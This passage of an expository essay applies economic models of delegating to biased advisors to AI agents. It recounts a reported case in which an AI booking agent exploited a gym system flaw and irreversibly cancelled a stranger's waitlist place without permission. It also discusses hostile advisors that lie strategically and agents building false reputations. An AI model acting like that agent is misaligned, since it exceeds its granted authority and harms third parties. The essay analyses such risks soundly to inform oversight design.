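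By the same rule, she can tolerate less bias in an advisor when she knows more herself. Suppose she reads a good book on investing and works out that her best fraction lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Now *L* is 0.2 and the most bias she can tolerate is 0.058. She would lose 0.003 by deciding alone, but would still lose 0.01 by delegating to the advisor with a bias of 0.1. She should therefore no longer delegate to it, although its knowledge and goals haven't changed.

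A decision-maker can tolerate less bias from an advisor whose information is imperfect. Ottaviani considers an advisor whose information equals *x* with probability *t* and is otherwise a random number, without the advisor knowing which. If *t* is 0.5 and the information points to 0.8, the advisor's best estimate is 0.65, halfway between 0.8 and the midpoint of 0.5. The decision-maker's expected loss from full delegation is then (1 − *t*²)/12 + *b*², which is lower than the loss from deciding alone only if *b* is below 0.289*t*. For an advisor whose information is right half the time, the bias must therefore be below 0.144. Ottaviani finds that delegation still beats advice whenever advice carries information.

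That calculation assumes that the advisor knows how unreliable it is. If an unbiased advisor takes its information at face value, her loss from delegating is (1 − *t*)/6. At *t* = 0.5 this is 1/12, the same as her loss with no advisor. If the advisor honestly told her its information, she could discount it herself and reduce her loss to 0.0625. The advisor might start to exaggerate if it noticed the discounting, but sincere overconfidence is still a reason to listen to an advisor rather than delegate to it. Such overconfidence is plausible, given what Linnainmaa and colleagues found about the portfolios of Canadian financial advisors.

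Dessein found that when the advisor's bias is larger, the person sometimes does best to delegate to an intermediary, who then listens to the advisor. Suppose the advisor's bias is 0.25, so that it can tell her nothing. An intermediary with a bias of 0.125 disagrees with the advisor by only 0.125, and can get it to say "low" or "high". If she delegates to him, she loses 0.016 from his bias and 0.036 from the information the advisor still doesn't convey, or 0.052 in total, compared with 0.063 if she delegates straight to the advisor. When the advisor's bias is 0.1, using the intermediary would instead increase her loss from 0.01 to 0.018.

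### When there are only a few answers or a few options

The case against advice rests on the advisor's temptation to distort the truth slightly, which is impossible when the truth comes in large steps. Wolitzky gives an example in which *x* can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias *b* of 0.1, an advisor that sees 1/4 would like her to choose 0.35. If it tells the truth, she chooses 0.25. The smallest possible lie would lead her to choose 0.5, which is further from 0.35. The advisor therefore tells the exact truth and she loses nothing, while delegating to an advisor that could pick any number would give her a loss of 0.01. In this example, the advisor stays exactly honest as long as *b* is no more than 1/8. Wolitzky notes that this fails once the steps become fine enough.

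Many real decisions also have only two options. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies a person who must approve or reject a project with advice from an expert who leans towards approval. Its examples include an editor who relies on a referee's report and a bank that relies on loan officers whose pay depends on completing loans.

Suppose, in the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, that 40% of loan applications are good. A good loan earns the bank 1 and a bad one loses it 1, so without advice the bank would reject every application and earn nothing. The loan officer shares the bank's gains and losses but also gets a bonus of 0.5 on each good loan. He sees a score between 0 and 1, and high scores are more common among good applicants. With the score distribution from the paper's examples, the bank would want to lend at scores above 0.6, and the officer at scores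 above 0.5.

If the bank delegates, the officer approves everyone above 0.5 and the bank earns 0.15 per application. If it asks for his advice, he recommends the same people. The bank suspects that some of them scored only 0.52, but it can't tell which, and it can't respond by lending them less. The recommended loans make money on average, so it approves them all and again earns 0.15. If the bank could read the scores itself, it would earn 0.16.

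With two options, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome as long as the bias is small enough for the recommendation to be worth following. In this example, that means a bonus of up to 5. With a larger bonus, the officer would recommend so many bad loans that the bank would do better to ignore him and reject everyone, and a bank that had delegated would lose money. For this kind of decision, keeping the final decision has no disadvantage for the person and protects her if the bias is large. The saver is in the opposite position only because she can adjust her choice by small amounts.

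### When the person knows something too

In all of the cases so far, the person knows only what the advisor tells her, but a bank often has its own view of an applicant. Garfagnini and colleagues give each side its own signal of equal quality, and advice then becomes strictly better than delegation, even when delegation is selective. Under selective delegation, the bank uses its own information to reject the hopeless cases and approve the obvious ones, and leaves the officer to decide the rest. A plain yes-or-no recommendation would do as well as selective delegation. But the officer can also send finer messages, such as "definitely" and "probably", and the bank can combine these with what it already knows, which nobody does under delegation.

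A person's private knowledge doesn't always improve communication with her advisor. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Moreno de Barreda on the model in which *x* can be any number. In that model, the better the person's own information, the less the advisor tells her. Someone considering keeping a decision because she has some relevant knowledge should ask how much the advisor would still tell her.

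### When the advisor is biased about some things and not others

Describing the advisor's bias with a single number *b* assumes the advisor is equally biased about everything. But a car salesman who wants the customer to buy a car may not mind which one. Wolitzky describes a model of this by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller knows how much each of two products is worth to a buyer, and only the buyer knows how much walking away is worth to her. All three values are between 0 and 1. The seller cares only about making a sale.

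If the seller tells the buyer "you should buy something", she learns nothing. But he can credibly tell her which of the two products is better, since he gains nothing by lying about that. The better product is worth 2/3 on average, so she buys with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and both sides gain.

In this example, the buyer can expect 0.625 if she decides without advice and 0.722 if she decides with the seller's advice. If she lets the seller decide, he always makes a sale, and she can expect 0.667 even if he picks the better product. She does best to follow his advice on which product to buy but decide for herself whether to buy at all. Wolitzky raises a doubt about models like this one, because the seller's honesty depends on his being perfectly indifferent between the products. A slightly higher commission on one of them could make him dishonest.

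*Shared Control and Strategic Communication* (Alonso, 2009) shows that giving up one decision can improve the advice a decision-maker gets on another. The paper considers two decisions that depend on the same facts, such as how much a company invests in computer systems and how wide a range of products a division sells. Suppose the decisions are complements, meaning that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, and the division's manager wants more of both than headquarters does. If headquarters controls both, the manager exaggerates demand to raise both. If the manager controls the product range, headquarters knows he will set it high and invests more in computers to match. He then gets part of what he wanted without exaggerating, so his reports become more informative.

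When the decisions are substitutes, the effect reverses. Headquarters would respond to the advisor's high choice on one decision by cutting the other, which would give him more reason to exaggerate. Alonso concludes that a person may want to "trade control for information" when the decisions are complements and the conflict is mild, but that one party should make both decisions when they are substitutes. In his model, sharing control helps headquarters only if the advisor is inclined to overstate. An advisor who wants less than headquarters does also reveals more when they share control, but not enough to make up for the decision headquarters gave away.

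### When the advisor chooses what to learn

In the basic model, the advisor already knows *x*. Real experts choose what to investigate, and that choice depends partly on whether they will make the decision or only advise. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, study an expert who can learn which choice is best for him, which is best for the decision-maker, or some mixture of the two. If he has authority, he finds out what is best for him and does it. If he can only advise, the decision-maker will discount advice based on that kind of research, so he needs to learn things that matter to her to have any influence.

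Suppose an architect wants a building to win prizes, while his client wants it to be cheap to heat. If the architect has a free hand, he will research façades, but if he has to persuade the client, he will need to learn something about insulation. Deimen and Szalay identify the problems in which the need to persuade leads the expert to gather information equally useful to both sides, and in those problems advice beats delegation. I think this is the most serious exception to Dessein's result, because it applies to any decision that needs new research, which includes most decisions that people hire experts for.

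Advice can also be less vague when the advisor has to pay for its research. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, adds an advisor who has to buy its information to Crawford and Sobel's model, and finds that the advisor passes on everything it learns. An advisor has no reason to pay for details it won't be able to use. The person may still end up poorly informed, because the advisor never looks for the details it would otherwise have left out.

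In Ottaviani's model, an advisor with full authority bears the whole cost of its research but shares the benefit with the person. Under fairly natural assumptions about costs, it therefore does less research than would be best for the two of them together.

### What people do in the laboratory

Everything above assumes that both sides reason perfectly and that neither minds lying. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang tested these assumptions in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006). One participant learned a hidden number and sent a message about it, and another then chose an action that determined what both earned. As the theory predicts, messages carried less information when Cai and Wang set the participants' interests further apart. But the messages were consistently more informative than in the most informative equilibrium, and the receivers relied on them more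 than the theory predicted. Average earnings were still close to the prediction.

Slightly more honesty from the advisor is enough to change the ranking in the table. With *b* = 0.1, theory allows two messages, which cover unequal parts of the range, and the decision-maker's loss from taking advice is 0.031, compared with 0.01 from delegating. If the advisor reliably told the truth about which third of the range *x* lay in, the loss from taking advice would fall to 0.0093, slightly less than the loss from delegating. With *b* = 0.05, the decision-maker would need to know truthfully which sixth of the range *x* lay in for advice to be better.

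Ottaviani's model offers one explanation for such candour that doesn't require anyone to dislike lying. Suppose that half of an advisor's clients are naive and do exactly what it recommends, and that it can't tell which ones they are. It can no longer exaggerate freely, because the naive clients would really act on an absurd recommendation and the advisor doesn't want that either. With *b* = 0.1 it settles on recommending *x* + 0.2 to everybody. A sophisticated client subtracts 0.2, recovers *x* exactly and loses nothing. The naive clients lose 0.04 each, four times what they would lose if all clients were naive, because the advisor exaggerates to make up for the sophisticated ones. A client who understands the advisor's incentives can therefore get excellent advice at the expense of clients who don't. (The model lets recommendations go above 1, and Ottaviani suspects that some of these effects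 would weaken if it did not.)

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, had participants choose whether to delegate a decision to an informed agent or keep it and hear the agent's message. In one game, delegating paid less than keeping the decision, even if the messages were useless. Participants almost always kept the decision, and the agents told the truth. In the other game, delegating paid more than keeping the decision and learning nothing, and participants delegated more often than not. When they kept the decision, some agents told them more than theory predicts.

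So people respond to the incentives roughly as Dessein's argument requires, but they lean towards keeping control. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found a stronger lean in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), where participants gave up expected earnings to keep making the decisions. This tendency may be partly a mistake and partly due to people valuing deciding for themselves. Some of it may also be sensible, because advisors are much more honest in experiments than in theory.

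### When the advisor is far more capable

The less a person understands the problem, the larger *L* is and the more bias she can tolerate, so the formula seems to strongly favor delegating to an advisor that knows vastly more than she does. But this argument only works if she knows *b*, and the estimates of *b* described earlier mostly came from averages over many advisors or from tasks that ordinary people can judge.

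Underestimating *b* can also do more harm than overestimating it. The advisor's knowledge can reduce her loss by at most 1/12, but the loss from its bias has no upper limit, because full delegation doesn't restrict what it chooses. Suppose the advisor has a 95% chance of having no bias and a 5% chance of having a bias of 1.5. The average bias is a seemingly tolerable 0.075, but the expected loss from delegating is 5% of 2.25 (the square of 1.5), or about 0.11. This is more than the 1/12 (about 0.08) she could gain from the advisor's knowledge, so she would do better to decide alone.

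The model also keeps *b* the same in every situation. An advisor whose goals match hers in familiar cases but differ in unfamiliar ones would look nearly unbiased in any record she could check. She would then delegate to it, even though its goals differ from hers in the cases where she most wants help.

Finally, in the model, both sides have the same options. An advisor that can do more than she can may have options she has never heard of, and then she cannot measure how far its preferred option is from hers. If she asks for advice, she at least hears about the option before anyone acts on it, whereas under full delegation she finds out afterwards.

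## Setting limits on what the advisor may decide

The saver can reduce the harm the advisor's bias does her under full delegation by announcing beforehand which fractions it may choose and letting it pick any of them. The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem of setting such limits in his 1977 dissertation and published a version of it in 1984. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits him with proving that the best limit in the model used here is a single unbroken range of fractions.

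### The best cap

The advisor always wants more than is best for the saver, so a floor would only raise choices that are already too high. The saver needs a cap, *c*, instead. The advisor then picks its preferred amount, *x* + *b*, if the cap allows it, and *c* if not.

The cap therefore changes the choice only when *x* is above *c* − *b*. In those cases *x* could be anywhere between *c* − *b* and 1, and the best single choice for that range is its midpoint. So the best cap satisfies

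*c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2,

which gives *c* = 1 − *b*. With *b* = 0.1 the cap is 0.9. The advisor gets its favourite choice while *x* is below 0.8, and invests 0.9 for anything higher. That is too much if *x* is 0.85 and too little if *x* is 0.95, but it is right on average.

Her expected loss has two parts. With probability 1 − 2*b* the cap makes no difference and she loses *b*². With probability 2*b* the advisor picks the midpoint of a range of width 2*b*, which costs her (2*b*)²/12, or *b*²/3, on average. Together these come to

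(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss from full delegation | Loss from deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The loss with the best cap rises with the bias *b* at a rate of 2*b*(1 − 2*b), until at *b* = 1/2 it reaches 1/12, the loss without an advisor. A capped advisor is therefore better than none for every bias below 1/2, whereas full delegation is better than none only below about 0.289. At *b* = 1/2 the cap is 0.5, and the advisor never wants less than that, so it always picks 0.5, as the person delegating would have done alone.

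When the bias is small, the cap saves little, and half of that saving comes from ruling out choices above 1, which she could never want. A cap that is too low can do harm. The saver who told her firm never to go above 60% would lose 0.027 if its bias were 0.1, almost three times what she would lose with no cap. If the bias were 0.3, she would lose 0.057 with the same cap, close to the least she could lose. So she needs a fair idea of *b* before she sets the limit.

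The same reasoning applies beyond this model. Under the conditions Ball and Gao assume, the cap should equal the choice the person would make if all she knew was that *x* was high enough for the advisor to reach the cap. They add that a more biased advisor should get less discretion.

### When to forbid something in the middle

In the standard case, the saver does not gain by forbidding a stretch of choices below the cap. Suppose she forbids a stretch of width *g*. An advisor whose favourite choice lies inside it picks the nearer edge, which is equally likely to be above or below the favourite. The choice is still too high by *b* on average, but it now also misses the advisor's favourite by up to *g*/2 in either direction, which adds an average of *g*²/12 to her loss in those cases.

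The result changes if the advisor's bias depends on *x*. For example, a timid fund manager might want to hold about half in shares whatever *x* is, and choose 0.4 + 0.2*x* if left free. He invests too much when *x* is low and too little when it is high, and the saver loses 0.053 on average. If she allows him only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks 0.25 whenever *x* is below 0.5 and 0.75 whenever it is above, and her average loss falls to 0.021. Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that, when the bias changes linearly with *x*, an unbroken range is best if the bias is not very sensitive to *x*, and a choice between two options is best if it is sensitive enough. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) found the exact condition under which an unbroken range is best for squared losses and any pattern of bias.

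A gap can also motivate an advisor to do research. Ball and Gao study an advisor that starts out ignorant and can put effort into research that may fail. With *b* = 0.1, an advisor whose research has failed would choose 0.6, the average best choice plus its bias. Suppose the saver forbids everything between 0.5 and slightly more than 0.7. The ignorant advisor then chooses 0.5. It likes 0.5 less than 0.6, so it has more reason to do the research. The saver prefers 0.5, because she would choose it herself if she knew nothing. The gap makes her worse off by about 0.0007 on average when the research succeeds and better off by 0.01 when it fails. She gains if research fails more than about one time in sixteen, even before counting the benefit of the advisor's extra effort.

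This trick works less well on an unbiased advisor. It too would choose 0.5 when ignorant, so any gap that punished its ignorance would also move the choice away from the person's best guess. Ball and Gao show that, for a range of research costs, she would therefore rather delegate to a slightly biased advisor than to an unbiased one.

### Keeping a veto

A cap rules out choices before the advisor has seen *x*. A veto instead lets the person wait for the advisor's proposal and then decide whether to block it. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the person worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

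But the advisor chooses its proposals to get them past the veto. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the saver gets a default of 0.5 if she blocks a proposal. If the advisor always proposed its favourite, she would subtract 0.1 to find *x*. She would block any proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, because *x* would be closer to 0.5 than to the proposal. An advisor that saw 0.58 would therefore propose a little over 0.7 instead of its favourite, 0.68. She would then start to distrust proposals just above 0.7 as well, and the advisor would have to go higher still.

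In the resulting equilibrium, the advisor proposes 0.9 whenever *x* is between 0.6 and 0.8. When she hears 0.9, she estimates *x* at 0.7, which is equally far from 0.5 and 0.9, so she has no reason to object. When *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the default stands. In all other cases, the advisor proposes its favourite and she accepts. If *x* is 0.65, she ends up with 0.9, although the advisor wanted only 0.75.

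The veto brings the choice closer to *x* when *x* is near the default, but this gain is smaller than the harm it does when *x* is slightly higher. Her expected loss with the veto is 0.0153, compared with 0.010 under full delegation and 0.0087 with the best cap. When the bias is large, the veto is better than full delegation. Because she can always block, her expected loss with a veto never exceeds the default's, which is 1/12, while the loss from full delegation has no such limit.

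Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* (2007) disputes the general claim. In his model, the veto is valuable because it can deter a manager from proposing poor projects that he would carry out if he were free to do so. When it does, the veto is better than delegation however small the disagreement, provided that poor projects are common enough. The model seems to fit a committee hearing proposals for new projects better than a saver adjusting a percentage.

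A veto also works better if the person can commit in advance to how she will use it. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers a legislature that commits to a probability of rejecting each proposal a committee might make. In its example, the legislature always approves proposals up to 0.394. It approves a higher proposal *a*, up to about 0.894, with probability 0.394/*a*, and rejects everything above that. A proposal of 0.788, for example, passes half the time. Because asking for more is risky, the committee does it only when it has good reason. The scheme depends on the legislature rejecting some proposals at random even when it would like to accept them.

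### When she cannot say what is likely

The best cap came from assuming that every value of *x* is equally likely. Someone entering an unfamiliar market may have no basis for this or any other assumption about how likely each value is. He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *Delegation without Priors* what limits a person should set if she knows the advisor's bias but not which circumstances to expect. She finds the largest expected loss each rule could produce at any value of *x*, then picks the rule for which that loss is smallest.

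With a fixed rule, she can minimize her worst-case loss by delegating fully if *b* is at most 1/2 and not at all if it is larger. If the advisor's information affects the choice at all, then for some *x* the advisor gets what it wants or something further from what she wants, and she loses at least *b*². If its information has no effect, her best choice is 1/2, which loses 1/4 when *x* is at either end of its range. For biases up to 1/2, the cap of 1 − *b* has the same worst-case loss as full delegation, *b*², so a cautious person gives up nothing by using it.

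The person can do better by choosing the limits at random. He and colleagues give an example with *b* = 1/2, where every fixed rule has a worst case of at least 1/4. With probability 1/3, the person fixes the choice at 1/4, and otherwise she lets the advisor choose anything from 1/2 to 1.

| Best choice *x* | Loss if fixed at 1/4 | Loss if free from 1/2 to 1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
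| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

The fixed choice protects her when *x* is low, and the free range does when *x* is high. The expected loss is lower at all other values of *x*, so her worst-case expected loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

The optimal rule is more elaborate. It always includes one low default action,

*a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½*e*^(1 − 1/*b*)).

It always forbids everything between the default, *a*₀, and 2*b* − *a*₀. Above that gap it may offer a range of choices. The person draws the range's floor and ceiling at random from distributions she fixed in advance. Sometimes the draw yields no range, and the advisor must take the default. The worst-case loss is *a*₀². For *b* = 1/2, the default is 0.408, the gap runs up to 0.592, and the worst-case loss is 0.166.

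The gap is meant to make the advisor accept the default. When *x* is 0, the advisor's favourite choice is 0.5, so it would prefer anything between 0.408 and 0.592 to the default. The gap rules out those choices, so the advisor accepts the default. As *x* rises, the choices above the gap become more attractive, and the advisor switches to them once its favourite choice passes the midpoint between the default and the floor. The floor therefore determines how strong the case for leaving the default must be, and the ceiling limits how far the advisor can then go.

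Randomness helps because both the person and the advisor dislike it. With squared losses, each one's expected loss is the squared distance between the average choice and the one they want, plus the variance of the choice. Under the optimal rule, the average choice and the variance both rise with *x* up to 1 − *b*. An advisor that acted as if *x* were higher than it is would get the higher average it wants, but the added variance would increase its loss. He and colleagues prove that no other scheme does better, including those in which the advisor reports *x* and the person then holds a lottery.

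The same rule can run as an approval process. The person announces the floor, and the advisor either keeps the default or applies to go beyond it. A lottery decides whether the application succeeds, and a successful advisor chooses freely up to the ceiling. He and colleagues compare this to companies that hold projects at a routine budget until they clear a hurdle and then release much larger sums. They suggest that it could explain why firms' investment tends to be either very low or fairly high. The comparison is loose, since a committee that judges projects on their merits doesn't approve them at random.

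The benefit of the random rule depends heavily on the bias. At *b* = 0.3 it lowers the worst-case loss from 0.090 to 0.081. At *b* = 0.1 the gap is about a hundred-thousandth wide and the improvement is too small to matter. The rule can also do worse than ignoring the advisor if the worst case doesn't arise. At *b* = 1/2, if every *x* were equally likely, the person would lose 0.146 on average under the optimal random rule and only 0.083 by ignoring the advisor and choosing 1/2. Someone with even a rough idea of which circumstances are likely should probably use that idea instead of planning for the worst.

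The rule also helps someone who is unsure how biased the advisor is. Suppose she knows only that the bias is between 0 and an upper bound, and may vary with *x* in any way. He and colleagues prove that the rule designed for the upper bound is still optimal. It therefore covers an advisor whose goals match hers in familiar cases and diverge in strange ones, as long as its bias is always upward and within the bound. However, if the advisor turns out to be harmless, she can do worse than under full delegation. With an upper bound of 1/2, an unbiased advisor that saw *x* = 0 would have to choose 0.408, and she would lose 0.166 instead of the nothing she would have lost under full delegation.

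### When nobody can list the options

In these models every option is a number on a line, so a person can specify which choices she forbids even if she cannot say which values of *x* are likely. She cannot do this when the advisor can choose options that never occurred to her.

A small case from Australia, which newspapers around the world reported in August 2026, shows what can then go wrong. Andrew Bird, who works in AI, was trying out OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act as an agent and use websites and other programs. His agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), he wanted it to book gym classes that often filled up quickly. The agent found that the gym's booking software did not properly check users' permissions and accepted bookings well before they were supposed to open. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent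 reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) reports that the agent made such bookings months ahead, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it only offered to.

Bird was fourth on the waiting list for one class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's reservation by trying it on the person at the top of the list. The cancellation went through, and the agent told Bird he was now third. He told it to undo this, and it replied that it had no way to put the person back. The agent apologised, and Bird had it write to the software provider about the flaw. The quoted messages come from Bird's side, and Engadget reports that neither Anthropic nor the booking software's developer had responded to requests for comment.

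Bird asked about the waiting list. An advisor without authority would have told him that the system allowed strangers to cancel each other's places, and he could have said no to doing so. But this agent could also act, and it found the answer by trying. If an agent can act, asking it only for advice doesn't safely withhold authority unless something stops it from acting while it looks for the answer.

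He could hardly have forbidden this in advance. Engadget asks whether he was supposed to request a gym class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". A cap works because a single number rules out everything above it, including choices the saver never considered. No number separates booking a class from removing a stranger from a waiting list. A list of forbidden actions blocks only the ones its author thought of, and a more capable agent will find more of the ones the author missed.

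The alternative is to list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. Bird could have allowed it only to make bookings during the normal booking window and to cancel his own bookings. That would have blocked the removal even if nobody had foreseen it. The software would have had to enforce the list, because an agent given the list only as an instruction could still misread or ignore it. Such a list also blocks good ideas that its author did not think of, just as a low cap stops the saver's firm from investing more when it should. The Indian Express, in a later article, cites research suggesting that people are more willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy. Too little autonomy makes an agent seem less useful, and too much makes people feel they have lost control.

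The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, said the incident was an example of a risk it had already warned about. It calls this risk "specification gaming", which means that an agent technically achieves its objective but in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad authority, and to have a person review and approve their actions. But booking a gym class looks low-risk. The risk came from what the booking system let the agent do, which Bird did not know when he set the task.

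### Bounding an AI agent's authority

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), proposes more detailed limits for AI agents that take on tasks from people and pass parts of them to other agents. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent could hold standing permissions based on its reputation or a safety certificate. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, the agent would get access only when it needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, and in some cases a human would have to approve first. One reason is that an outsider may trick an agent into misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

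Permissions would also specify which operations an agent may perform with each tool. An agent might be allowed to read certain rows of a database but not change them, or to run only one function. If it hands part of its task to another agent, it could pass on only the permissions that part requires, so that a fault far down the chain cannot spread to everything the first agent controls. Separate rules would govern which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent that is good at a task may still be a poor judge of whom to trust with it.

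The limits would loosen as the agent earned trust. A new agent would face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a good reputation would work with little interference. For the saver, this means raising the cap as the estimate of *b* falls. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest that other agents issue separate credentials for particular skills, which would replace a single reputation score.

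The framework would also restrict delegation to work whose results someone can check. If a task is too subjective or complex to verify, the person, or the agent acting for her, should break it into smaller pieces until each has a pass-or-fail test. Tasks with irreversible effects, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, would need stricter controls than drafting an email. Minor tasks could skip these requirements, which would take more effort than they were worth.

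Bird's request would probably have counted as a minor task, because it involved no large payment and anyone can cancel a gym booking. A check on the result would have found him one place higher on the waiting list, as he had hoped. Of the limits that Tomašev and colleagues propose, the limit on operations would have been the most useful, but only if it allowed the agent to cancel Bird's own bookings and no one else's. A general permission to cancel bookings would have let the agent remove a stranger.

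## Deciding when the advisor's goals are unknown

All the limits so far depend on knowing the advisor's bias, or at least how large it could be. But often a person can only estimate how likely the advisor is to share her goals.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) mainly proposes an experiment with chess advisors, but it also gives a simple example. A prize is behind one of *N* doors. The advisor knows which one, and the person has no idea. The advisor names a door, and then the person opens any one door she likes. With probability *p* the advisor is friendly and wants her to win, and otherwise it is hostile and wants her to lose.

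### Following an advisor that is probably hostile

If she picks a door at random, she wins with probability 1/*N*. If she opens the door the advisor names, she wins whenever the advisor is friendly, so her chance is at least *p*. She should therefore follow the advice if *p* is above 1/*N*. With ten doors, following an advisor that is 80% likely to be hostile still raises her chance of winning from 10% to at least 20%.

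She has very little to lose, because a hostile advisor can take away only the 10% chance she started with. Miller and colleagues make the same point about a chess player in a nearly hopeless position. He should probably take advice even from someone who wants him to lose, since he will almost certainly lose without it.

The same comparison works for other decisions. Let *G* be what she gains by following a friendly advisor instead of deciding alone, and *H* what she loses by following a hostile one. Following is better on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which means

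*p* > *H*/(*G* + *H*).

In the doors example, a friendly advisor raises her chance of winning from 1/*N* to 1, so *G* is 1 − 1/*N*. A hostile one lowers it from 1/*N* to 0, so *H* is 1/*N*. *G* and *H* add up to 1, and the formula gives 1/*N* again.

The rule is so lenient because the worst thing behind any door is an empty room. Suppose instead that one door hides a trap whose harm to her is five times the value of the prize, and that she can choose to leave every door closed. A hostile advisor will send her into the trap if she follows its advice. Now *G* is 1 and *H* is 5, so she should follow blindly only if the advisor is more than 5/6 likely to be friendly, however many doors there are.

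### Why a hostile advisor can't always lie

In the doors example without the trap, the advisor may be too likely to be hostile for her to follow it. If a hostile advisor then always named an empty door, it would help her, because she could avoid that door. With two doors and a 30% chance that the advisor is friendly, she would open the other door and win 70% of the time. With more doors she would gain less, because a lie rules out only one of them. But each door the advisor didn't name would still hide the prize with probability (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1), which is above 1/*N* whenever *p* is below 1/*N*.

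So the hostile advisor has to name the right door some of the time. If it does this with probability *q*, the door she hears hides the prize with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. The advisor wants that to equal 1/*N*, so that the named door is neither better nor worse than any other. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1/*N* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

With two doors and *p* = 0.3, a hostile advisor tells the truth two times in seven. If the person is certain that the advisor is hostile, its probability of telling the truth, *q*, is 1/*N*, so it can name doors at random.

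Her chance of winning is then 1/*N* whatever she does. The advice is worthless to her even if the advisor is friendly, because a hostile advisor would also say anything a friendly one could. Once *p* rises above 1/*N*, the hostile advisor goes back to lying every time, because she will follow the advice anyway and lying keeps her chance of winning down to *p*.

Under full delegation, a hostile advisor doesn't need to tell the truth, because she can't react to what it does. It opens an empty door, so she wins with probability *p*, even when *p* is below 1/*N*. If she keeps the choice, she never does worse than 1/*N*. For a decision like this one, where she either opens the named door or doesn't, listening is therefore at least as good as delegating. The same was true for the bank that took advice on loans.

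### When a good deed proves something

Miller and colleagues also describe a longer game in which a friendly advisor can prove itself. The person opens two doors, one after the other, and hears a suggestion before each. One door hides a large prize, another a small one, and the rest are empty.

Suppose the prizes are worth 100 and 10. A friendly advisor names the great prize first. If the person finds it, she trusts the second suggestion too, and otherwise she ignores it. A hostile advisor could win her trust by giving away the great prize, but it would give up 100 in order to keep her from a prize of 10. It has no reason to do this, so she can safely treat the great prize as proof that the advisor is friendly. (She has to be willing to follow the first suggestion, so the chance of friendliness can't be too low to begin with.)

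The result changes when there is also a trap that makes her lose 1,000, but only if she opens it second. A hostile advisor will give away 100 for the chance to take 1,000, so it too names the great prize first. Finding the prize therefore no longer helps her tell a friendly advisor from a hostile one. Miller and colleagues conclude that nothing a friendly advisor could do in the first round would earn her trust in the second, because a hostile one would do the same.

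A favour is evidence of friendliness only if a hostile advisor would lose more by doing it than it would gain from being trusted. A fund manager who has looked after a client's small sums honestly for years has shown that he won't cheat for small sums. If the client then hands him everything she owns, his record is much weaker evidence of what he will do, because a thief would also have had good reason to be honest with small sums until he was trusted with more.

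### Trusting the advisor's beliefs

The friendly advisor in these games knew exactly where the prize was. A real advisor can share a person's goals completely and still be wrong, so the person also has to ask how accurate its beliefs must be before she lets it decide.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) compares deferring to someone with giving them power of attorney. You defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's opinions than with your own, while the aims remain yours. The paper calls the condition on your beliefs that makes this rational "total trust". You totally trust an advisor if, for every quantity and every number *t*, learning that the advisor expects the quantity to be at least *t* would make you expect at least *t* too. The quantity might be next year's return on a fund, the number of days until a house sells,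 or the probability of rain.

Dorst and colleagues proved that, when a person and her advisor have the same goals, delegating every possible decision is rational exactly when she totally trusts the advisor's beliefs. "Rational" here means that she wouldn't expect to do better on any decision by choosing for herself, given what she knows now.

One half of the theorem has a short proof when there are only two options, such as a deposit and a share. Suppose she would pick the deposit herself. The advisor overrules her only if it expects the share to do at least as well, which means it expects the share's return minus the deposit's to be at least zero. If she totally trusts the advisor, then on learning this she also expects the difference to be at least zero. So she never expects to lose when it overrules her. The proof for more than two options is longer.

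An invented example illustrates the other half. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 40% chance that her house will sell this month. There is a 50% chance that her estate agent will say 90%, in which case she believes the house has an 80% chance of selling. Otherwise he will say 40%, in which case she believes it has no chance. She doesn't totally trust him, because if he said 90%, she would expect only 80%.

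Suppose she is now offered a ticket that costs $85 and pays $100 if the house sells. If the agent decided for her, he would buy it whenever he thought the chance of a sale was 90%. She would put the chance at only 80% in those cases and expect to lose $5 each time, so she does better to refuse the ticket herself. Wherever total trust fails, anyone can construct such a decision by setting the price between the payout the advisor expects and the payout she would expect after learning his estimate.

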